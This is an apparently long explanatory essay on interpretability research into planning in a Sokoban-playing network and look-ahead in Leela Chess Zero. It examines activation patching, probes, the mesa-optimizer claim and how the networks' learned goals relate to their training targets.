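Part of the disagreement is about facts. The competing plans researchers have seen are routes for a single box. Sokoban is hard largely because boxes get in each other's way, and a conventional solver would compare whole sequences of pushes involving all four boxes. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this network has no unified representation of the position and considers each box separately. This fits a failure in the 2024 paper, where the agent in one level keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

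Researchers could test whether the network compares whole solutions by using levels in which each of two boxes has two good routes but only one combination of routes solves the puzzle. If it does, the signals for the routes in a combination should rise and fall together in its path channels. If it only compares routes box by box and repairs conflicts afterwards, the choices should start out independent. Present evidence supports saying that the network searches, in a loose sense, for routes for individual boxes, but nobody has shown it searching over complete solutions.

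### What remains unexplained

The 21 channels without a label are the most obvious gap. Taufeeque and colleagues call them "not very useful" in an appendix table, but write in the main text that they are sometimes important and seem to come into play on harder levels. The researchers are confident that these channels affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because some of the path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. That would mean that the unlabelled channels influence which plan the network adopts, which is why the researchers call them heuristics, but nobody has worked out what the heuristics are.

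They may also guide how routes grow. The extension kernels alone would spread a route in every open direction, but routes tend to grow toward boxes and targets. This happens only when the box and the target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other, and the researchers can't yet explain it.

The researchers also don't know how the network switches between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The path channels show where each box will go, and the long-term channels hold some moves back until later, but their account includes no component that decides when to switch.

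Small details that shouldn't matter can also affect the choice of plan. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan, and these switches don't track changes in the best solution. This could happen when competing plans are closely matched and the change slightly favors one of them, but the researchers have not traced any such case to its cause. For these levels, knowing the algorithm is not yet enough to predict which route the agent will take.

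## What goal do the Sokoban network's plans serve?

FAR.AI has called this network a mesa-optimizer from the start. In the forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues presented it as the clear-cut example that the field had lacked. Their 2026 ICLR paper goes further and says that the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" matters because other researchers had argued in 2023 that transformers solve small regression problems internally, which is a kind of optimization but doesn't involve acting in an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues add that the network's learned values differ harmlessly from its training reward, because those values ignore plan length.

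Taufeeque and colleagues compare these values, the activations in the path channels, to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning gives the expected total reward for taking each action in each situation. On this view, a strong box-right activation at a square means that pushing a box right from there is expected to bring a high total reward. The comparison has some merit because signals of success and failure spread along a route from targets and obstacles, and the direction with the stronger activation generally prevails.

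But the activations are not estimates of reward. Suppose the last box is $n$ pushes from its target and the agent never has to walk between pushes. The final push earns 11 points (1 for the box and 10 for the level), each step costs 0.1, and training counts a reward 3% less for every step of delay. A correct Q function would then give

$$Q(n) = 11 \times 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1\,(1 + 0.97 + \dots + 0.97^{\,n-1}),$$

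which is about 8.5 for a route of 7 pushes and 6.5 for a route of 13. The path channels contain no such decline with length.

### A longer route with a head start

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to timing. Routes grow a few squares per tick, so a short route usually connects the box to the target before a long one does. Competition between directions then removes the long route. If this is right, a long route with a head start should win.

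In one test, researchers built a board where a box could reach its target by a left-hand route of length 13 or a right-hand route of length 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, each with two squares missing. The network completed both, then kept the longer route and erased the shorter one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one.

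The two trials differed only in the size of one gap, so the length of the whole route can't explain which route won. Which route connected first doesn't fully explain it either. With equal gaps, both routes reached the target, and the longer one won because it arrived with stronger activation. The experiment also covers only one board. This network sometimes breaks ties by direction, so the long route may have won partly because it was on the left. Repeating the experiment on a mirror image of the board would test this, but the paper doesn't report that control.

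### The network's estimate of future reward

The network also has an output that estimates future reward. Training used this estimate to measure whether the agent's moves had gone better or worse than expected, but a different output chooses the moves. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network computes the estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. More active squares mean more steps to come, and therefore less reward.

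Earlier probe results fit the guess that the network counts squares. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on the averages of the network's channels over the whole board, which removes most information about location. The probe still explained between 95.2% and 99.5% of the variation in the estimate. An average over a board of fixed size is close to a count, but this result shows only that a count would be good enough to predict the estimate. A direct test would add a stray piece of route far from any box and check whether the estimate falls.

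If the guess is right, the network has information about the length of its plans but doesn't use it to choose between routes. In the experiment above, it chose a route almost twice as long as necessary, although anyone who took this output as the network's goal would conclude that it tries to save steps.

### Why training favours short solutions

A 30-step solution earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, and a 40-step solution earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. The difference comes entirely from the step penalty.

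However, training maximized discounted reward, and discounting also favours short solutions. Discounted to the start, the final push is worth about 4.5 points at step 30 and about 3.4 at step 40. The ten extra step penalties add only about 0.35 to the difference. If the other boxes reach their targets at the same time in both solutions, the longer one earns about 1.5 points less in total, and the step penalty accounts for less than a quarter of that gap.

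Training would therefore have favoured short solutions even without a step penalty. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied had the same discount and a step penalty only a tenth as large, and it also took the short route by default. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that the path channels match neither discounted nor penalized reward, but they mention only the penalty when they describe how the network's values differ from the reward, which understates the mismatch.

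The discount can even favour a solution with more steps. Suppose one solution takes 30 steps and places its first box at step 5, while another takes 29 steps and places its first box at step 20. If the second and third boxes are placed at the same times in both, placing the first box earlier adds about 0.32 points and the extra step subtracts about 0.18. The 30-step solution therefore scores higher on the discounted reward used in training, but lower if the rewards are added without the discount. So even "the training reward" is an ambiguous description of a goal unless it specifies whether the discount is included.

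### Is "first to connect" a goal or a side effect?

There is a reasonable case for calling the network's preference among routes a goal. The competition between routes depends on a quantity inside the network, and changing the stored routes changes which one wins. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network's "true value in this case" is to pick the plan closer to completion. If an inner objective is whatever a system's own search selects for, this preference seems to qualify, and it does differ from the reward.

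The best argument against this comes from the same experiment. The board and the two complete routes were the same in both trials, and only the starting memory differed, but the network chose the long route in one and the short route in the other. No fixed scoring of the two finished routes could produce both choices, unless it scored them as equal and something else broke the tie. "First to connect" describes how the network built a plan rather than what the plan would achieve on the board.

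Breadth-first search, a standard way of finding paths, works similarly. It explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and stops at the first complete path. This path is the shortest, although the program doesn't need to compare lengths. If someone started the search with a long path almost finished, it would return the long path. We would still say that its goal is to find a path, and that the order of exploration usually makes the path short. Likewise, I think the best description of the Sokoban network is that its plans aim at a usable route from a box to a target, and that the routes are usually short because of how they grow.

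Training may not have had to teach the network to take short routes, because a small filter carries information only one square at a time, whether or not the reward favours short solutions. Retraining the network with no step penalty and no discount would help settle this. If it still took short routes, the habit would come from the design.

Training may also have taught the network something about saving steps. After pushing a box right, the agent is on its left and must walk at least two steps to get above it and push it down. A route with eight pushes and one turn therefore takes at least 10 steps, while one with eight pushes and four turns takes at least 16. The network's preference for straight routes fits a reward that penalizes each step. In their informal notes on individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues record that removing one path channel made solutions slightly longer on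 some levels. The agent also switches between boxes in a way that saves walking, though this switching is unexplained. The claim that plan length plays no part is therefore better supported for the competition between two routes than for the agent as a whole.

The claim about mesa-optimizers also depends on whether the network represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The strength of a route is a poor candidate for that objective, for the reasons above. The kernels and channels that detect targets and make routes end there are a better one. Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel in the last layer that is positive at boxes and targets still to be dealt with and negative at targets that already have a box, with F1 scores of about 93% for both. They measured how well this channel matches the board but not how editing the channel affects the plan. The case for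 a represented objective would be stronger if marking a filled target as unfilled made the network send another box there. Even then, the edit might only change the network's representation of the board, as with the cheese channels in the maze network.

The Sokoban network is a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer than the maze solver that fills dead ends, and it is a good example of learned planning toward a recognizable goal. But it is a proven mesa-optimizer only if rules about where routes start, stop and fail count as a represented objective.

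### Rival goals and boards that would separate them

At least four goals fit most of what the agent does on ordinary levels:

- **Full reward:** earn as much discounted reward as possible, including the step penalties.
- **Finishing:** get every box onto a target, however long it takes.
- **Placing boxes:** end with as many boxes on targets as possible.
- **Connecting:** give each box that is not on a target a usable route to one, without comparing whole solutions.

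On an ordinary solvable level, all four lead to boxes on targets. The boards below would separate them.

| Board | Full reward | Finishing | Placing boxes | Connecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box is stuck from the start, and the other three can reach targets | Place three quickly | No preference | Place three | Place three |
| The agent can place three boxes by step 10 and lose the fourth, or place all four around step 80 | Place three quickly | Place all four | Place all four | No preference |
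| A box already on a target has to move aside and come back | Move it | Move it | Move it | Leave it |
| A long route has a head start over a short one | Short route | No preference | No preference | No preference |

The board with the stuck box is the simplest. An agent whose only goal is to finish the board gains nothing by placing the remaining three boxes, while the other goals all favour placing them. The step penalty doesn't change this, because FAR.AI's agent can't stop and loses 0.1 per step whatever it does.

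The discount reverses the choice between placing three boxes now and four later. Without it, and with a limit of 120 steps, placing three boxes earns 3 − 12 = −9 points, while finishing at step 80 earns 14 − 8 = 6. With the discount, the three early boxes are worth about 2.3 points at the start, while the four late boxes and the finishing bonus together are worth about 1.3. Avoiding the penalties for the last 40 steps adds only about 0.2 to the value of finishing, so an agent that maximized discounted reward would give up the level.

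The researchers have published only one of these four tests, the one with the head start. Its result is evidence against the agent choosing between routes based on the full reward, but it can't distinguish between the other three goals. Much of the data for the stuck-box test may already exist, since the agent fails many hard levels. Researchers could find the step at which the agent makes a level unsolvable, then count how many boxes it goes on to place, out of those that can still reach targets.

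The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built separate short-sighted behaviour from far-sighted behaviour. They don't show whether an agent wants to finish the level or just to get the most boxes on targets. The tempting first push puts a box on a target but blocks the way to another, and either agent would avoid it because waiting lets it place both boxes. Since thinking steps help on these levels, the agent seems to fail for lack of time, not because it prefers a quick point.

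### Lost levels and unusual boards

When a level can no longer be solved, FAR.AI's agent walks in circles until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded these cycles from one of their pacing measurements, and they describe the agent as seeing that the level is locked. The circling is weak evidence about the agent's goals, although it looks like giving up. If no more boxes can reach targets, every move carries the same penalty, so walking in circles without touching a box is as good as anything else under the full reward. The circling also fits a network that has no routes left to follow and has not recognized anything about the level as a whole. It would be informative if it began while other boxes could still reach targets, but the researchers describe it only after the agent has placed its last box.

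Bush and colleagues tested their agent on boards unlike any in its training. They reasoned that if the agent's search aims to connect boxes to targets, it should try to do so on any board that contains both, even one without the agent's character. The network formed plans on boards without the character, where none of its actions could move a box or earn a point. On some of these boards it later stopped representing any plan, and the researchers can't explain why.

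This result modestly favours connecting boxes to targets over the full reward as the goal of the plans, but it is better evidence about what triggers planning than about what the planning is for. Training included no boards without an agent, so the network never had to learn not to plan on one. If a box and a target are enough to trigger a route, the network will plan routes even where they are useless.

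The agent also formed plans on boards with five or six boxes and as many targets, although it had trained only with four. This makes it unlikely that the network learned a fixed routine for four boxes. The result doesn't help distinguish between the goals in the table, because placing the extra boxes would serve all of them.

The levels with changing walls are more informative. The agent planned a way around new walls, which any of the four goals would lead it to do, but in two of five levels it kept its longer route after a shortcut opened. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. This result resembles that of the head-start experiment, except that here the network built the longer route itself. It fits a network that looks for a workable route better than one that compares routes by reward, although the two agents were trained differently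 and there are few examples.

Conflicts over targets give mixed evidence about connecting. In five handmade levels, the agent that Bush and colleagues studied first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them elsewhere. Its planning evidently takes some account of the limit of one box per target. FAR.AI's agent usually resolves such conflicts too. In the one level where Taufeeque and colleagues show it failing, it puts one box on a target, pushes it off, puts another box there, and repeats this indefinitely. Each swap loses a point and regains it, and the steps in between lower the score further. This would serve none of the first three goals, but an agent that connected each box separately might well do it. The failure is rare, though, so it may only show that the network sometimes plans badly for a goal it usually pursues well.

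## What shows that the chess network looks ahead?

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero's network without the engine's search program, so the network picked each move after a single pass over the current position.

This network has about 109 million parameters, more than 80 times as many as FAR.AI's Sokoban agent, and nobody has traced its procedure through the weights as researchers have for that agent. The evidence addresses the narrower question of whether the network represents moves later than the next one and uses them to choose its next move.

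The network plays strong chess without search. On the website Lichess, a bot using only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600, well ahead of most amateurs but clearly behind the best players. This skill could come from look-ahead or from many rules of thumb for recognizing good moves.

### One token per square

The network is a 15-layer transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares, and a small network that processes each square separately. After every layer, each square has its own list of 768 numbers.

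The score for a move depends only on the final lists for two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that if the network stores its next move on that move's two squares, it might store later moves on their squares too.

The original network received the current position and the previous seven. The researchers planned to make small changes to positions, and it would have been difficult to invent a plausible history for each altered board. They therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) to behave the same with or without a history, and then showed it only the current board. The fine-tuned version was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two. The researchers have only informal evidence that its inner workings stayed the same, so strictly speaking their results describe the fine-tuned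 version.

### Choosing puzzles and altering them

One puzzle illustrates all the main tests. As before, each player's turn counts as one move.

| Move | Player | What happens | Landing square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | The knight goes to g6 and gives check | g6 |
| 2 | Black | The pawn on h7 captures the knight | g6 |
| 3 | White | The rook goes from d4 to h4, checkmate | h4 |

White gives up the knight to draw the pawn away from h7. This opens the h-file, the black king's column, and the rook mates along it. The sacrifice makes little sense to a player who hasn't noticed the mate on the third move.

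Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The network under study gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

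Cruz, who reused these puzzles, gives the two thresholds for the weak network as 5% and 70%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In the final version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues explain that they kept only solved puzzles because, when the network fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and researchers don't know which one to look for. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later found signs of the correct line in some puzzles the network failed to solve.

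These conditions favour look-ahead. They also favour sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The researchers did not tune the filter on their experimental results, so the selection is unlikely to have created the effects they found, but it limits how widely those effects apply. In the discussion of his and his colleagues' forum post, Erik Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Nobody has measured how often the network looks ahead over a whole game.

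The researchers also needed a slightly different version of each position for activation patching. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept the candidates that reduced the network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's probability for it. From these, they chose the one that least changed the weak network's probabilities overall. They wanted to spoil the winning line for a reason that a weaker player would miss. In the example, the change is on h6, between the rook's landing square and the king.

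### Swapping activations on one square

In the first experiment, the researchers ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for one square, after one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured how much this reduced the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of that move.

In the example, the swap matters most at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. The h6 and g6 results were expected, because the two boards differ only at h6 at the start, and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6 at the end. The h4 result is more interesting because the rook doesn't reach that square until the third move. The square is empty on both boards, so any difference there comes from the network's own computation.

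The same pattern held on average over all the puzzles. After layer 10, swapping the third move's landing square reduced the log odds by 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square. Swapping that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

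Most of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the effect was weaker in the puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the reply's square did not stand out either. This is a slight problem for the look-ahead account, since White's third move wins only if Black has no good answer to the first. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

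### Cutting one attention link

If the network stores something about the rook on h4, that information has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. The researchers looked for the route by swapping the output of one attention head at a time. Of the 360 heads, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

A head's attention pattern is a 64 × 64 table of how much each square receives from every other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 entries was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

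Cutting the link can have a large effect, although it is only one of about 1.5 million attention entries. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so L12H12 can't be the only way for later moves to influence the first. In the puzzles where the reply lands elsewhere, the comparison reversed, and the other 4,095 entries in L12H12 mattered more than the link.

Other heads seem to work out what a piece could do after its future move. The researchers found 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In each puzzle, they took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of its landing square. In the example, they blocked the rook heads at h4, except for the link back to d4, so that the network could still represent the rook's move but not what the rook attacks from h4.

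Blocking the right heads at the right square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking the right heads at a random square, made little difference. The researchers ran this test only on puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so the example shows how the test works but isn't part of the result.

In the final version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the swaps and cuts using the network's estimate of its winning chances instead of its move probabilities, and the results were similar. This is reassuring but not independent evidence, because the two outputs share nearly all of their computation.

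### Reading the third move

The remaining question was whether the activations reveal what the third move will be. The researchers trained a probe modelled on the L12H12 link. Let $h_y$ be the activations for square $y$, and let $t_1$ and $t_3$ be the landing squares of the first and third moves. The probe learns two matrices, $U$ and $V$, and a constant $c$, and predicts

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

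The first probe scores how well each square matches the first move's landing square, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the probe has to pick out h4 when given g6. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from, which here is d4.

On puzzles held back from training, the first probe found the correct landing square 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe was right 15% of the time on a network with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would be right only 1.6% of the time, but even an untrained network probably passes on information about where the pieces stand, so 15% is the better baseline for the 92%. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the test on solved puzzles and reached 90%.

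The random network shows that the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself, but the probe could still be combining ordinary chess knowledge, such as which squares near the king are undefended, into a good guess about the third move. The weak network would be a tougher baseline, since it knows some chess but can't find these moves. The high accuracy also depends on how the puzzles were selected, because nobody could reliably predict the third move if the opponent had several good replies.

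Together, the three experiments are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. They don't show that it has a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. The Sokoban edits redirected the agents, but the chess experiments only removed or corrupted information about the third move. The researchers did not write in a different third move and check whether the network then chose a first move that prepares it.

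### Could it be recognizing patterns?

A reader commenting on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues argued that the network may simply recognize tactical patterns that span several moves. In the example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can block the check by moving back to h6. Such a network would also need information about h4, so corrupting that information would hurt its play in the same way.

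The reader argued that real look-ahead is a general procedure. A player who works through the moves can see that the bishop blocks the mate even if they have never seen such a block before, but a pattern learned without that exception would fail.

Erik Jenner replied that there is a spectrum between learned patterns and look-ahead, with no obvious dividing point. A network might learn this mate for one set of squares, for mirror images, for any rook mate along an edge, or for any line that traps a piece. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which do the same job in many positions.

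A sufficiently detailed pattern could still count as look-ahead as defined here, so the objection applies better to the stronger idea that the network plays the moves through internally. It has considerable force against that idea, because none of the three experiments measures how well the network handles new combinations. The reader proposed removing one type of mate from the examples used to train a network to predict forced mates, but keeping it in those used to train it to choose moves. A network that looks ahead should still predict the mate, because it can follow its own moves to the end. Jenner expected a narrow type of mate to carry over whether or not the network looks ahead, if both predictions relied on the same layers, so even this test might not settle the matter.

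### Longer lines

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. The example is type 112 because its first two moves land on the same square and its third lands on another. The results differ a great deal between types.

For any three moves in a row that start with the player's, the effect of swapping the last landing square depends on the pattern:

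| Landing squares | What happens | Effect of swapping square C |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Intermediate |
| A, C, C | The opponent moves, and the player captures that piece | Weakest |

This order held for moves 1 to 3 and for moves 3 to 5. L12H12 also followed the order fairly closely, and in some types it carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's. If the network had learned a separate method for each distance into the future, we would have no reason to expect the same order twice. The repetition is some of the best evidence that the network reuses a general mechanism, although a few types, such as 12334, don't fit the pattern.

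The evidence is much weaker for the seventh move. Swapping its square had little effect, the order of the patterns held only partly, and a probe for the square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz also had to accept easier puzzles to find enough long ones, about 2,200. Cruz's summary that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead is accurate but generous. It is safer to say that information about the fifth move often matters, and that the seventh is near the limit of how far the network looks ahead.

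In three-move puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single attention head mattered much, so nobody knows how later moves affect the first in those puzzles. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, plays a similar role in longer lines that don't.

Probes could read the squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth, well, but swapping those squares had no significant direct effect in any type where they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Information about likely replies is evidently present, but so far there is no causal evidence that the network uses it.

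### One line or several?

Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line in each puzzle. A network could look ahead without search by considering one promising line and, if that line fails, falling back on a move that generally looks safe.

Cruz therefore looked for positions in which the network assigned a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, and a high probability to one continuation after each. The two lines also had to use different squares and not end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met these criteria.

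For the two lines, A and B, swapping the landing square of B's first move made the network favour A, which is unsurprising because the score for B's first move depends on that square. Swapping the landing square of B's third move often made it favour A too, and the same held with A and B reversed. L12H12 carried information back along each line, with little crossing between them.

This is good evidence that the later moves of two lines can matter at the same time, but weaker evidence that the network compares the lines. The move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's, even if the network never compares the two lines before the final step. The effects were also smaller than in ordinary puzzles, and the groups behind the plotted results contained 36 to 111 puzzles each.

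Two lines are also far fewer than a search program would examine. Cruz found that later moves matter but didn't show that the network stores a value for the positions they lead to, so the results don't establish search in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. Cruz also acknowledges that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Tracing a newer network

All of these experiments start with a suspected future move and test for it. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to map everything that contributes to a chosen move in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. BT4 also has 15 layers but is wider, with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads per layer. Without search, it solved 97.0% of Lichess puzzles with a mate in two and 70.7% of those with a mate in five, counting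 only the winner's moves.

The researchers trained simplified substitutes for each layer's attention heads and for the small network that processes each square. Each substitute describes the layer's work with 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any one square. Some features have a clear meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here". To explain a move, the researchers proceeded as follows:

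- Remove each active feature's contribution in turn and record how the move's probability changes.
- Keep the most influential features, 200 in the main example.
- Remove each of these and record which later features change.
- Draw a link wherever a later feature changes by more than a tenth.

They call the resulting diagram a reasoning pathway.

One of their diagrams covers the same knight sacrifice on g6. It includes features for the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a cluster of features for a rook attack at h4. A feature in the last layer carries information about that attack back to g6. This matches the account from the older network, although the researchers were not looking for h4. The diagram also adds information about the opponent, whose pawn can capture the knight because it defends g6. But the pawn already defends g6 in the current position, so those features need not represent the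 capture as a future move.

Lin and colleagues intervened most thoroughly in a different position, where White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move only 28.8% and slightly preferred a pawn capture. Copying a feature for "an enemy rook defends this square" onto h7 reduced the mating move to 9.3%. Removing the feature for White's own pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%, almost the same as taking the pawn off the board. The features clearly affect the network's choice and help explain its blunder. But because the mate is immediate, these results provide little evidence about whether the network looks ahead to later moves.

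Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves in a position. The average overlap was 7.05% of the two sets combined, or roughly 13 shared features out of 100. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. The low overlap is consistent with this, but it could also mean that the network applies an unrelated rule of thumb to each move. Some separation would arise in either case, because the network scores each move from that move's own squares.

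The evidence for look-ahead in BT4 comes from individual diagrams, with no count of how often such pathways occur. A diagram may also leave out steps that matter, because the substitutes are imperfect copies. They explain more than 60% of the variation in each layer's output, with the attention substitutes doing worst in the middle layers. Repeating the single-link test on BT4 over thousands of puzzles would show whether the route from h4 to g6 is typical of the newer network or specific to one well-chosen example.

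## What was the chess network trained to do, and does look-ahead decide its moves?

The two main outputs of Leela's network were trained on different targets. The policy output, which picks the moves in the look-ahead experiments, learned to match how often a tree search had visited each move. The value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, learned from the results of games Leela played against itself. People often describe Leela as a program that learned from winning and losing those games, which is accurate only for the value output. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* article, for instance, describes reinforcement learning "based on the outcome" of the games.

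### What each output learned from

The method comes from AlphaZero, a program that Silver et al. (2017) trained by having it play against itself. A tree search chooses the moves for both sides, and the network guides the search. Starting from the position on the board, the search repeatedly follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into its estimate for every move along the line. At each step, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

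$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{T}}{1 + n_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the average evaluation found so far after that move (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), $P_a$ is the probability that the policy output gives the move, $n_a$ counts visits to the move, $T$ counts visits to all the available moves together, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose the policy output gives a quiet move a probability of 0.6 and a sacrifice 0.1, but their evaluations are 0.1 and 0.7. After nine visits to the quiet move and one to the sacrifice, with $c = 2$, the scores are about 0.48 and 1.02, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. If its evaluation stays high, the sacrifice soon gets most of the visits, even though the policy output gave it a much lower probability.

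Each move's share of the visits becomes the policy output's training target, $\pi_a = n_a / T$. If $p$ stands for the policy output's probabilities, and $v_z$ for the probability that the value output gave to the game's actual result $z$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = -\log v_z.$$

The policy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares, regardless of who wins the game. If a move received 80% of the visits and the player later lost, the network still learns to give that move a probability of 80%.

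Game results affect the policy output indirectly, because the value output's evaluations influence how often the search visits each move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which search makes the network a stronger player, and that player's games then train the network. The whole loop can fairly be called reinforcement learning, but each update to the policy output trains it by imitation.

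Leela was trained to imitate a program that searches in the strict sense, so its look-ahead is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agents' plans that planning can arise from reward alone. However, the training data contained only the search's results. For each position, the network received the share of search visits that went to each legal move, with no record of the lines of play the search had examined. It had to learn its own way of reaching similar results in a single pass, and in principle it could have relied on rules of thumb. Tests by Jenner and colleagues indicate that in selected puzzles it also uses information about later moves.

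### Reading a move out of every layer

A network might work out a winning line and still play something else. Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek looked for such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026). They studied the same Leela network, mostly in its original form, which takes the game's history as part of its input.

Their method is a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's own output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. Every layer in Leela rescales the activations after adding to them, and the output stage takes rescaled values as input. The researchers therefore pass the activations through the later layers with everything those layers would add set to zero, leaving only the rescaling. The result is the move the network would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. This method adds no trained parts, which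 is an advantage because a decoder trained to reproduce the final answer would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to find.

To check that the readouts were meaningful, the researchers had them play one another. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the readout was rated 609 after layer 0, 997 after layer 6, and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network reached 2,268. Most of the improvement comes in the last few layers, and the last layer alone adds about 600 points.

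The network's preferred move can change several times from layer to layer. In one puzzle that the network solves, Black sacrifices a knight on g3 and then mates with a rook on h6, much like the example with White's knight on g6. The sacrifice first ranks highest after layer 6, with a probability of 27%. A losing queen check leads after layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move leads after layer 12. The sacrifice leads again after layer 13, with 49%, and ends at 88%.

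### Solutions that the last layers drop

In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, using the filters from the original look-ahead study. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so the network would have completed the winning line if it had played the first move. About 46% of the lines end in checkmate.

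The definition gives the network many chances to be right. Early layers favour captures and checks, and 98.3% of the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so some readouts will give the right move without any look-ahead.

To address this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. In 85.9% of the 5,597 positions that suited the test, swapping the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the network's odds for the correct move more than the same swap on nearly all random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

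These tests show that information about the winning line is present and affects the correct move's probability. They don't show that look-ahead made that move the network's top choice. To test this, the researchers took 2,068 positions in which look-ahead was present and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, then cut the attention link that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% when they instead cut the most active other link in the same head. Cutting both the original link and the corresponding link in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control.

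Those figures are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes. They show that in hundreds of positions look-ahead produced a winning move that the last layer then demoted. The same may not be true of all 8,648, because in many of them the readout may have been right by luck. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks too, but ran the causal tests only on this one.

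### A preference for cautious play

In 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the network replaces the solution with a quiet move, although 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. The paper attributes this to "safety priors", a preference for cautious play that is unrelated to AI safety.

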